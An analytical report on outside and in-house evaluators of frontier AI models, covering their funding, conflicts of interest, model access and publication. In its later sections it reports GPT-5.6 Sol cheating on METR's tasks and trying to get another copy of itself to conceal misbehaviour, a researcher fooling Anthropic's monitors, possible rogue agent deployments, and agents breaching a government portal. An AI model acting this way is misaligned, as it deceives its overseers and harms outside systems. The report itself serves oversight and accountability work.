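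Jackson would rather have governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Governments already intervene informally in decisions about who gets a model. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI received a request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But the administration made these decisions, and nothing in the US centre's list of tasks lets its evaluators block a release. Giving the centre that power would also conflict with its job of protecting American technology from regulation abroad.

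### Gaps and overlaps

The table compares what METR, AISI and the US centre say they cover with the categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework. "Not named" means the evaluator's description of its work doesn't mention a subject, though the evaluator may still address it.

| Subject | METR | AISI | US centre | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Main concern | Yes | Not named | Partly, as a research category |
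| Cyberattacks | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Not named, but tests for it | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Not named | Yes | Foreign influence only | No |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Foreign competitors' progress | Not named | Not named | Yes | No |

Testing of whether models can persuade people depends heavily on AISI. The EU's code of practice adds some coverage by requiring signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but it leaves the testing mostly to the labs. METR focuses on loss of control, so its work doesn't cover a model that does exactly what a terrorist asks. AISI has the widest range, but the examples it gives don't include company-wide assessments like the ones METR now does. In-house teams have the least reason to study rivals' models. They are also the most likely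 to have reason to overlook their own company's failings.

By contrast, AISI, the US centre and the labs all test for cybersecurity risks, as do other governments. On 30 October 2026 Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Only a few hundred specialists work outside the labs, so it is reasonable to ask whether several of them should be measuring the same danger while other dangers go almost unexamined.

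Testing a model again is clearly worthwhile when the second evaluator uses a different test. PortBench cast doubt on a claim about coding that Z.ai had based on standard benchmarks. Much of the US centre's other work on GLM-5.2 didn't repeat Z.ai's, since the company had published no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. AISI's simulations also added to OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

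The case is weaker when two evaluators run the same public benchmark. Their scores may differ only because their setups differ. The US centre says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. Matching scores can also mislead if both evaluators use the same tools. To test GLM-5.2, the centre used Inspect, AISI's free testing software, including a ready-made version of one science test. Sharing software saves scarce staff time, but a mistake in that version could give both AISI and the US centre the same wrong answer.

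## Who pays, and does the money shape the findings?

AISI can cover more dangers than METR or the US centre partly because it has far more money. AISI depends on taxpayers, METR on donors, and an in-house team on the company whose models it tests. Any of these funders could pressure an evaluator by threatening to stop paying, and an evaluator may try to please its funder even without a threat.

### How much each evaluator has

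The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, nearly $90 million at early 2026 exchange rates. It also has priority access to public supercomputing through a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but that sum shouldn't be counted as part of the institute's budget.

METR took in much less, $13.6 million in 2024, its first full year as an independent organisation. It spent $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filing. Donations made up 99.7% of its income and investments the rest, and it earned nothing from selling services. It finished the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

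METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a scheme at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together behind ambitious projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the scheme raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, and that about $17 million of this was for METR. Some of METR's share may already be in its 2024 accounts, so it shouldn't be added to that year's income. METR has hired more people since then, and its spending is probably higher now.

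The US centre's budget is less certain. The usual figure is $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress passed the spending bill in January with an explanatory statement on how agencies should use the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement, under which NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand its AI work through the centre. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million. The word "expand" also leaves open whether the centre could draw on other NIST funds on top of this money.

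NIST's research account rose by $392 million, but the whole increase went to projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to slides for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). NIST planned to protect priorities such as critical and emerging technologies and spread the cuts over its other work, which probably helped the centre. Even so, if the centre received the full $10 million and nothing else, AISI had nearly nine times as much, although most of the leading labs are American.

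No comparable figure seems to be public for in-house teams, whose costs are part of the company's overall spending. A lab's executives can pay for as much testing as they think worthwhile, and can move the staff and computers to other work without asking a donor or a legislature.

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR has the strictest published rules on lab money. It takes no funding from AI companies and no payment for assessing their risks. METR's *Why donate?* adds that the organization cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" seem to cover an employee who pays into a charitable fund and then recommends that the fund give some of that money to METR.

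The rule used to be looser. In a 2025 fundraising post, *FYI*, METR said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that senior decision-makers gave nothing and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The later ban removes the risk of lab employees supplying almost half of METR's income, but it excludes people who are likely to have both the money and an interest in the subject. Its wording also doesn't mention outside investors or former employees, who can own shares in a lab without working there.

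METR's donors now include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Pew, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled funds. Having many donors makes it easier to survive the loss of one, although METR's $17 million share of the Audacious money was more than its total income in 2024. Donors who give through its main online donation service can't put restrictions on their gifts, such as tying them to a particular test.

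Governments also pay METR. METR lists AISI among its funders, and under a contract with the European AI Office it advises on assessing loss-of-control risks. These payments connect METR to other bodies with an interest in its work, though they don't make it dependent on the labs. If METR and AISI agree about a model, for example, a reader should know that AISI has funded METR. The European AI Office also supervises some of the companies that METR assesses. An adviser on a particular risk has some reason to keep its client interested in that risk, which could push METR towards finding more danger.

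The labs still support METR in kind, through free tokens. METR has named Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

There is little to object to when a developer supplies free tokens for a test of its own model, because it is covering part of the cost of that test and METR gains little beyond the ability to run it. But in 2025 METR said that several labs also gave it continuing free access for research outside particular evaluations. This is closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less research. METR calls its free tokens "significant", but their value is unclear.

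In *FYI*, METR gave employee donations and free model access as examples of its own conflicting incentives. It has since banned the donations but still accepts the free access. One practical reason for treating them differently is that METR can replace a donor, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. Even if METR insisted on paying the full price, OpenAI could refuse to serve it. But paying would remove the gift and show how much METR's research costs without help from the companies it studies.

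METR has published unwelcome findings about companies that supply its tokens. In a risk report covering February and March 2026, it found that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also reported that its researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. The same report contained reassuring findings, including that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation. The unwelcome findings are evidence against the claim that free tokens keep METR from publishing criticism. They are weaker evidence about subtler effects, such as whether METR avoids projects that might jeopardize its access, because those projects would never appear in a report.

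### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should be fairly compensated and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo presents this as a temporary arrangement until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying evaluators to look promising.

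Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It also doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A lab can therefore buy an evaluation at the market price but can't also give Apollo a large grant for general expenses, which might matter far more to Apollo than any single fee.

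There is a good argument for making labs pay for testing. They profit from the models, and testing is part of the cost of selling a dangerous product responsibly. When METR tests a model for free, its donors cover a cost that a rich company could easily pay. Those donors might do more good by funding work that no company would commission, such as a study that compares the labs' failings. Fees can also grow as labs release more models, whereas a charity has to persuade donors to give more.

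METR says independent funding leaves it free to choose its research and also helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator that charges by the job has to consider whether the client will hire it again. Apollo's fee doesn't change if it finds that a model deceives its users, but the lab may hire another evaluator next time. A rule against contingent fees doesn't prevent this, because it covers only payment for the current job.

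Apollo published these norms in November 2025, shortly before announcing its change to a for-profit company. It now also builds products. A product sale is neither a grant nor an investment, so the published rule doesn't clearly stop Apollo from selling software to a lab it also evaluates. If such sales exceeded its evaluation fees, Apollo would have more to lose by offending a customer.

Evaluators can charge less than a market price without working for free. SecureBio, for instance, asks some companies to cover its costs. Donors then don't have to fund the work, and SecureBio doesn't profit from each test, but a nonprofit with salaries to pay may still want the work to continue.

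Labs also help fund the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that pays for outside research on alignment. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI later announced new partners, another £12 million and the first 60 grants, bringing total support to £27 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a grants company's blog, reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed the programme. If the £27 million includes OpenAI's contribution, OpenAI's share is about a fifth.

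OpenAI's funding creates a much weaker conflict of interest than a lab paying for AISI's tests would, because the money goes to outside researchers and AISI doesn't need it to pay its own staff. But AISI still tests OpenAI's models while running a programme that would be smaller without OpenAI's help. METR's rule against company funding would prohibit such an arrangement.

### What pollution auditors did when factories stopped paying them

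Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether AI evaluators report differently when the company being tested chooses and pays them. However, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a well-known experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a customer.

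The economists worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in the first group kept hiring their own auditors, while those in the second were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians then back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their readings. In the second year, auditors in the second group also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

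Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, which suggests that the reform didn't work merely by bringing in more honest people.

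The reform also led factories in the reformed group to cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work at the same time, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. They don't show that central payment alone would have produced honest reports, or that back-checks would have worked if factories had still picked their own auditors.

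### What this means for AI evaluators

Gujarat's factories could punish an honest auditor by hiring a different one, without making the fee depend on the result. This is a serious problem for Apollo's approach, because its rule against contingent fees doesn't stop a lab from doing the same. METR's refusal of payment solves only part of the problem, because a lab can still choose which outside evaluator tests its unreleased models. Losing that access would hurt METR much as losing a customer hurts a commercial auditor.

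A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would have labs pay into a common fund and let a third party choose the evaluators and set their fees. This would meet Apollo's demand that evaluators receive a fair price and address much of METR's concern about taking money from the company under test. Whoever ran the fund would have considerable power over evaluators, so the fund's independence from labs would matter. Labs would also have to give up control over which evaluators get access, and they may resist that more than the cost.

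Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators. A pollution auditor can measure the emissions of many kinds of factory, but a specialist in AI deception can't easily replace a specialist in viruses. Labs would also worry about giving secrets to an organisation they hadn't chosen. A fund could choose randomly among evaluators in a field that has several qualified ones, such as cybersecurity, but other fields may have only one or two.

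Back-checks are also harder for AI evaluations. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and take another reading, though readings vary a little from day to day. Two honest AI evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model because they set it up differently, so penalizing every disagreement would be unfair.

A second evaluator could still rerun a random sample of tasks with the same settings, or score saved records of what the model did. This would be a good way to catch careless or invented results, but it wouldn't catch an evaluator who chose an easy test to please the developer, because the repeat would be just as easy. Someone would also have to review the choice of tests.

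The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce. Gujarat had legal limits on emissions and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them, so a truthful reading could cost a polluter money. Many AI evaluations have no legal limit to compare their results with. If a lab can release the model whatever the evaluator finds, better reports may inform the public without making the model safer.

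The size of the effect in Gujarat is also a poor guide to how biased AI evaluations are now. Auditors there falsified large numbers of readings, and there is no evidence that METR, Apollo or AISI has done anything similar. AI evaluators often publish their methods, and other researchers can sometimes catch a false result by testing the released model. Money is more likely to affect which tests an AI evaluator proposes, how thoroughly it tests the model and how prominently it reports an awkward result.

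### Pay, shares and former colleagues

Lack of money can also make an evaluation worse without anybody being biased, because an evaluator that can't afford the right staff may miss a fault. METR said in *FYI* that the labs' safety arguments were becoming more complex and depended increasingly on details of how the labs trained their models. To assess these arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab, and it said that fundraising limited its recruitment as the labs offered ever higher pay.

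METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". In 2024 salaries took up about half of its spending, and nobody listed in its tax filing received more than about $275,000 in pay and benefits, including money from related organisations. But base salaries leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal at a successful lab and which a nonprofit doesn't have. In spring 2026 METR recruited an experienced chief operating officer and researchers from leading doctoral programmes, and it credits donors with helping it do so.

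The clearest personal conflict of interest for in-house evaluators is that they may own shares in the company whose models they test. If they report a danger that delays a release, those shares may fall in value, so they have a financial reason to accept a reassuring explanation when the evidence is unclear. They won't necessarily hide the danger, and many people join safety teams because they take such dangers seriously.

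One proposed remedy is to pay safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay level with that of other employees. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, but a good launch would no longer directly make them richer. Taking away their shares without replacing the value would make safety work less attractive than building more capable models. Some people also think that employees who own shares are more persuasive inside the company, since they can argue for a delay that would cost them money too. This may help them in internal discussions, but it doesn't give outsiders more reason to trust their findings.

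Some lab employees have pledged to give part of their shares to charity. A pledge reduces what they personally stand to gain, but they may still want the shares to rise so that their chosen charities receive more. METR couldn't be one of those charities while the donor worked at a frontier lab.

Outside evaluators can have similar conflicts, particularly if they used to work at a lab and kept their shares. Apollo recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation from any part in evaluating it. METR says it is committed to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. Recusal gives firmer protection than disclosure, because a reader who learns that an evaluator owned shares can't tell how much this affected the evaluation. But recusal is hard for a small organisation, which may have to exclude the person who best understands how that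 lab trains its models.

Personal ties are harder to deal with than shares. An evaluator may have to criticise a friend's work. Apollo's recusal rule covers only financial interests, and extending it to every former colleague would worsen the shortage of evaluators. A narrower rule could bar people from judging systems they helped build or teams led by a close friend or partner, but still let them explain technical details to the colleagues who do.

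AISI has a related problem as an institution, because it both tests the labs' models and works with the labs to improve their safety and security. If its staff help design a safeguard and then test it, they are partly checking their own work and may be slow to see a flaw in an approach they recommended. Having a different team run the test would reduce this risk, and AISI can do that more easily than METR or Apollo because it has more staff.

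## What does each evaluator get to see?

An evaluator with enough money and no conflict of interest can still learn little if a lab only lets it type questions into an unreleased model. Labs' own teams start with far more access. Outsiders' access depends on the lab, the model and the purpose of the test.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of extensive company documents. An evaluator that can't examine the model's internals may be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves), even with the full training data.

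### What each level of access can show

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice computer network, and the model fails. The failure could have several explanations, and each added level of access helps rule one out.

When a model fails a task, an evaluator using the public product can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Query limits may also leave the evaluator with too few attempts to draw a conclusion. The test shows what an ordinary customer could do with the product that day, but it comes too late to influence the release.

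The main advantage of pre-deployment access is that the evaluator can run the same test while the lab can still add protections or hold the model back. But the lab may keep changing the model until launch, so the version the evaluator tested may differ from the one the public gets.

Testing a model with its safeguards off helps evaluators tell whether the safeguarded model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused. SecureBio, for example, asks for a version without filters or safety training. If that version fails too, the safeguards probably didn't cause the original failure.

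A model's chain of thought may show that it failed because it misread the instructions, ran into a broken tool or decided to fail on purpose, or that an apparent success was a cheat. This evidence is reliable only if the model writes down its real reasons. METR therefore approves of labs that don't train models to make their reasoning look better, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

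Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. A model that failed the network test may succeed after a little fine-tuning on similar tasks, which suggests that it was already close to having the ability. Evaluators may also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. They can then directly compare how likely the model is to give each of two answers, instead of asking the same question a hundred times and counting. These probabilities help less with a long task, where success depends on thousands of small steps.

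With access to a model's internals, evaluators can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. They can look for patterns that accompany lying, for example, or alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of openly available models in which researchers used such methods to find harmful behaviour that they had missed with ordinary questioning. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

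From company documents and staff, an evaluator can learn things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the lab's own tests gave a different result, whether its agents have misbehaved inside the company, and whether anybody noticed. Brundage and colleagues call access to these sources "outside-the-box" access and treat it separately from access to the model, because an evaluator can have either without the other. For instance, when METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees.

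Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions without safeguards, chain of thought | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, safety filters' responses | Full internals |
| Information | Outline of the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal results | Detailed testing methods and settings | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data |
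| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |

They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, but accept that others could read the code differently. They worked from published accounts, which may not reflect what labs give evaluators in private.

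The common labels for access can mislead, because researchers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, while Brundage and colleagues count it as "grey-box". An evaluator that claims grey-box access may therefore have fine-tuned the model or only read its reasoning.

### What the labs and outsiders actually see

A frontier lab holds its models' weights, training records, source code and past test results, so its in-house team can in principle see everything in the table. The team can test successive versions of a model during training, retest after a fix, and ask the engineer who prepared the data what went into it. Labs can restrict which employees use sensitive systems, so individual members may see less. Outsiders have very limited access to source code, training data and internal test results, according to Brundage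 and colleagues.

The US centre has broad access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that specialists from across government may take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

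OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements with the centre to fit the Trump administration's AI priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five companies take part voluntarily. The agreements also let the centre test models in classified settings, which METR would struggle to match. An evaluator may need secret information about a weapon to judge whether a model's answer about it is dangerous, and it can use that information only in a classified setting. NIST's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, chains of thought or internals, so it's unclear how deeply the centre can examine a model.

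The US government can also act on what it learns before a release, as when it asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch and released the models first to a small group of partners.

The government's access became harder to judge in August 2026, when the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House didn't release the document, the measures it would use or companies' start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump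 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

Labs voluntarily give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to leading models before deployment. AISI says that its work with companies also gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Its access differs between labs, though. When AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full chains of thought of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

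AISI and the US centre have had particularly deep access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters gave to particular messages. The evaluators could therefore see how close a blocked request had come to passing, while an attacker using the public product has to guess why it was blocked.

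Voluntary access can also depend on another country's government. Anthropic didn't give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

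METR negotiates access for each project and sometimes gets a lot. For its risk assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly its abilities were growing, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This small nonprofit may therefore have seen more of how these companies work than a government institute does when it tests a single model. But METR had agreed that any company could leave without public notice, which may have made the companies more willing to take part.

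Comparisons like these rely on what labs and evaluators choose to disclose. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff against confirming even that they lack access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what they can access.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software, updated its answers to METR's risk questionnaire, and shared incidents in which the model had misbehaved. This was good access for a pre-release test, but METR still couldn't say how capable the model was.

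METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A time horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

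GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same standard software, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

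| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Seven months earlier, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a much narrower interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

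Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may only have taken the easier route. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, because they show where its success rate starts to fall.

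Deeper access to the model might not have solved this. METR could already read the model's reasoning and detect many of its cheats, but it had too few honest attempts at the long tasks. To get more, it would have needed tasks with fewer loopholes or instructions that made cheating less likely. METR thinks the wording of the task and the general instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It could have tried different wordings, but that takes time, and building new long tasks takes longer.

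METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible given the available evidence, but it made METR's conclusion less independent, since some of that evidence came from the model's developer.

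By contrast, more access would have helped METR assess the model's behaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so METR thought the company would probably also catch something worse.

That argument has a weakness, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss the skilful kind. METR recognises this and says it could become *more* worried if later models appeared to behave better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR says telling them apart would require deep access to the lab's internal systems.

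### Models anyone can download

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public, because they can download it and run it themselves without telling the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of this kind on DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 was another.

An evaluator with the weights can do everything in the table's AL3 column, including reading the chain of thought, removing the safeguards, fine-tuning the model and studying its activations. It can also keep an exact copy for years so that other researchers can repeat the test. A developer can change or retire a closed model at any time, which may make old results impossible to check. Fine-tuning is especially useful here because criminals can also download the weights and modify the model, and testing only the original could miss what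 a modified version might do.

Public weights don't include the training data, the developer's own test results or interviews with its staff. An outsider can find out what DeepSeek's model does but not whether DeepSeek knew about a fault before publishing the model. The evaluation also comes after publication, when the company can no longer recall downloaded copies.

Outsiders therefore have the deepest access to models that are usually not the most capable. GLM-5.2, for example, was still behind the leading American models, which are closed. Researchers can develop methods on open models, but they need a lab's help to test whether those methods also work on closed ones.

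### Limits of time and computing power

Evaluators who are allowed to test a model may get very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and as of January 2026 no lab appeared to have given outsiders longer than that.

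Outside evaluators with three weeks or less rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun those that broke, so they are more likely to underestimate what the model can do. In-house teams also have release deadlines, but they can start work on early versions while the model is still in training.

Computing power determines how many attempts an evaluator can give a model at each task. If the model succeeds in five out of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A hundred attempts at a short question use little computing, but a hundred attempts at a task that would take a person a week can use a great deal, and the evaluator may have dozens of such tasks to run.

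More money only partly makes up for limited access. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about five times its total income in 2024. It can use that money to build better tests in advance, but not to get more time with an unreleased model. Similarly, AISI's access to public supercomputers is more useful for open models than for closed ones. Closed models normally run on the developer's or its cloud provider's machines, so an evaluator can only work as fast as the lab lets it send queries.

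### Why labs limit access

Labs have commercial secrets to protect. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returns. An evaluator that works with several labs might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Documents about training data are particularly sensitive, because a competitor could copy the methods they describe.

Access can also weaken security. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a safety filter would be valuable to an attacker, and someone with enough access to the model's internals might be able to reconstruct part of it. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a model with its safeguards off, for example to help with a cyberattack. Arranging access safely also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing the release.

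Charnock and colleagues mention one less respectable concern, that a company's reputation may suffer if worrying behaviour becomes public. A lab could cite security when refusing access even if it is really worried about embarrassment, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the real risks with methods that other industries already use. A lab can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use selected tools through a controlled connection. It can give them accounts that expire, record what they do, and have them read sensitive documents on its premises. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. The researchers believe that labs could already offer AL2 without significant danger if they took such precautions.

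This is persuasive on theft, because an evaluator that never holds the weights can't easily lose them. It is less persuasive on misuse, since anyone with a working account can copy down what the model tells them. The misuse argument has become stronger since the paper was written in January 2026, because the newest models are much better at hacking. Labs still give METR and the US centre models with their safeguards turned off, so they evidently think the risk is acceptable with some evaluators. Labs are likely to prefer evaluators that they know and that can afford good security, which makes it harder for new ones to enter the field.

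### When the test itself is a danger

In 2026, AI systems being tested reached real computers outside the test. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June and accessed files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. According to Mint, an Australian government website was reportedly a target during testing.

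Even OpenAI, one of the richest labs, failed to contain its own agents. An outside evaluator that gives the same models tools and removes their safeguards faces a similar problem, usually with fewer security staff. Labs therefore have a stronger case for checking an evaluator's security before sharing a model, but the failure doesn't show that testing is safer when labs do it alone.

Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

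METR has tried to reassure labs by describing how it protects their secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a lab shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's software.

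METR puts new staff through background checks and has them practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. In its policy, METR warns them about everyday risks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen, and it keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also restricts most services to approved devices, monitors its systems for intrusion, and has its security tested at least once a year.

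These measures are mainly designed to stop people from leaking or stealing information. Some, such as tight limits on who can use a model, would also reduce misuse. But a lab that was worried about an agent escaping during a test would separately need to know how METR isolates the agent from the internet. The secrecy also makes scoring mistakes harder to catch, because METR colleagues outside the project can't read the model's answers.

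## Who decides what the public learns?

An evaluator with deep access learns a lab's secrets, so the lab usually wants some control over what the evaluator publishes. It may ask only to remove trade secrets, or it may want the power to block a whole report. Government institutes and in-house teams need permission from different people to publish, but they also know more than they make public.

### From secret pilots to published reviews

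METR first tested unreleased models in its 2023 pilots, when it evaluated GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later explained that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform decisions about release. It described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations, and said nobody should think it had audited either model.

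The public learned something about the GPT-4 test because OpenAI described it in the model's system card. OpenAI acknowledged there that the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and hadn't seen the final version, which was better at solving problems. But OpenAI decided what to include, and if the testers had disputed its account, their agreement with the company would have limited what they could say.

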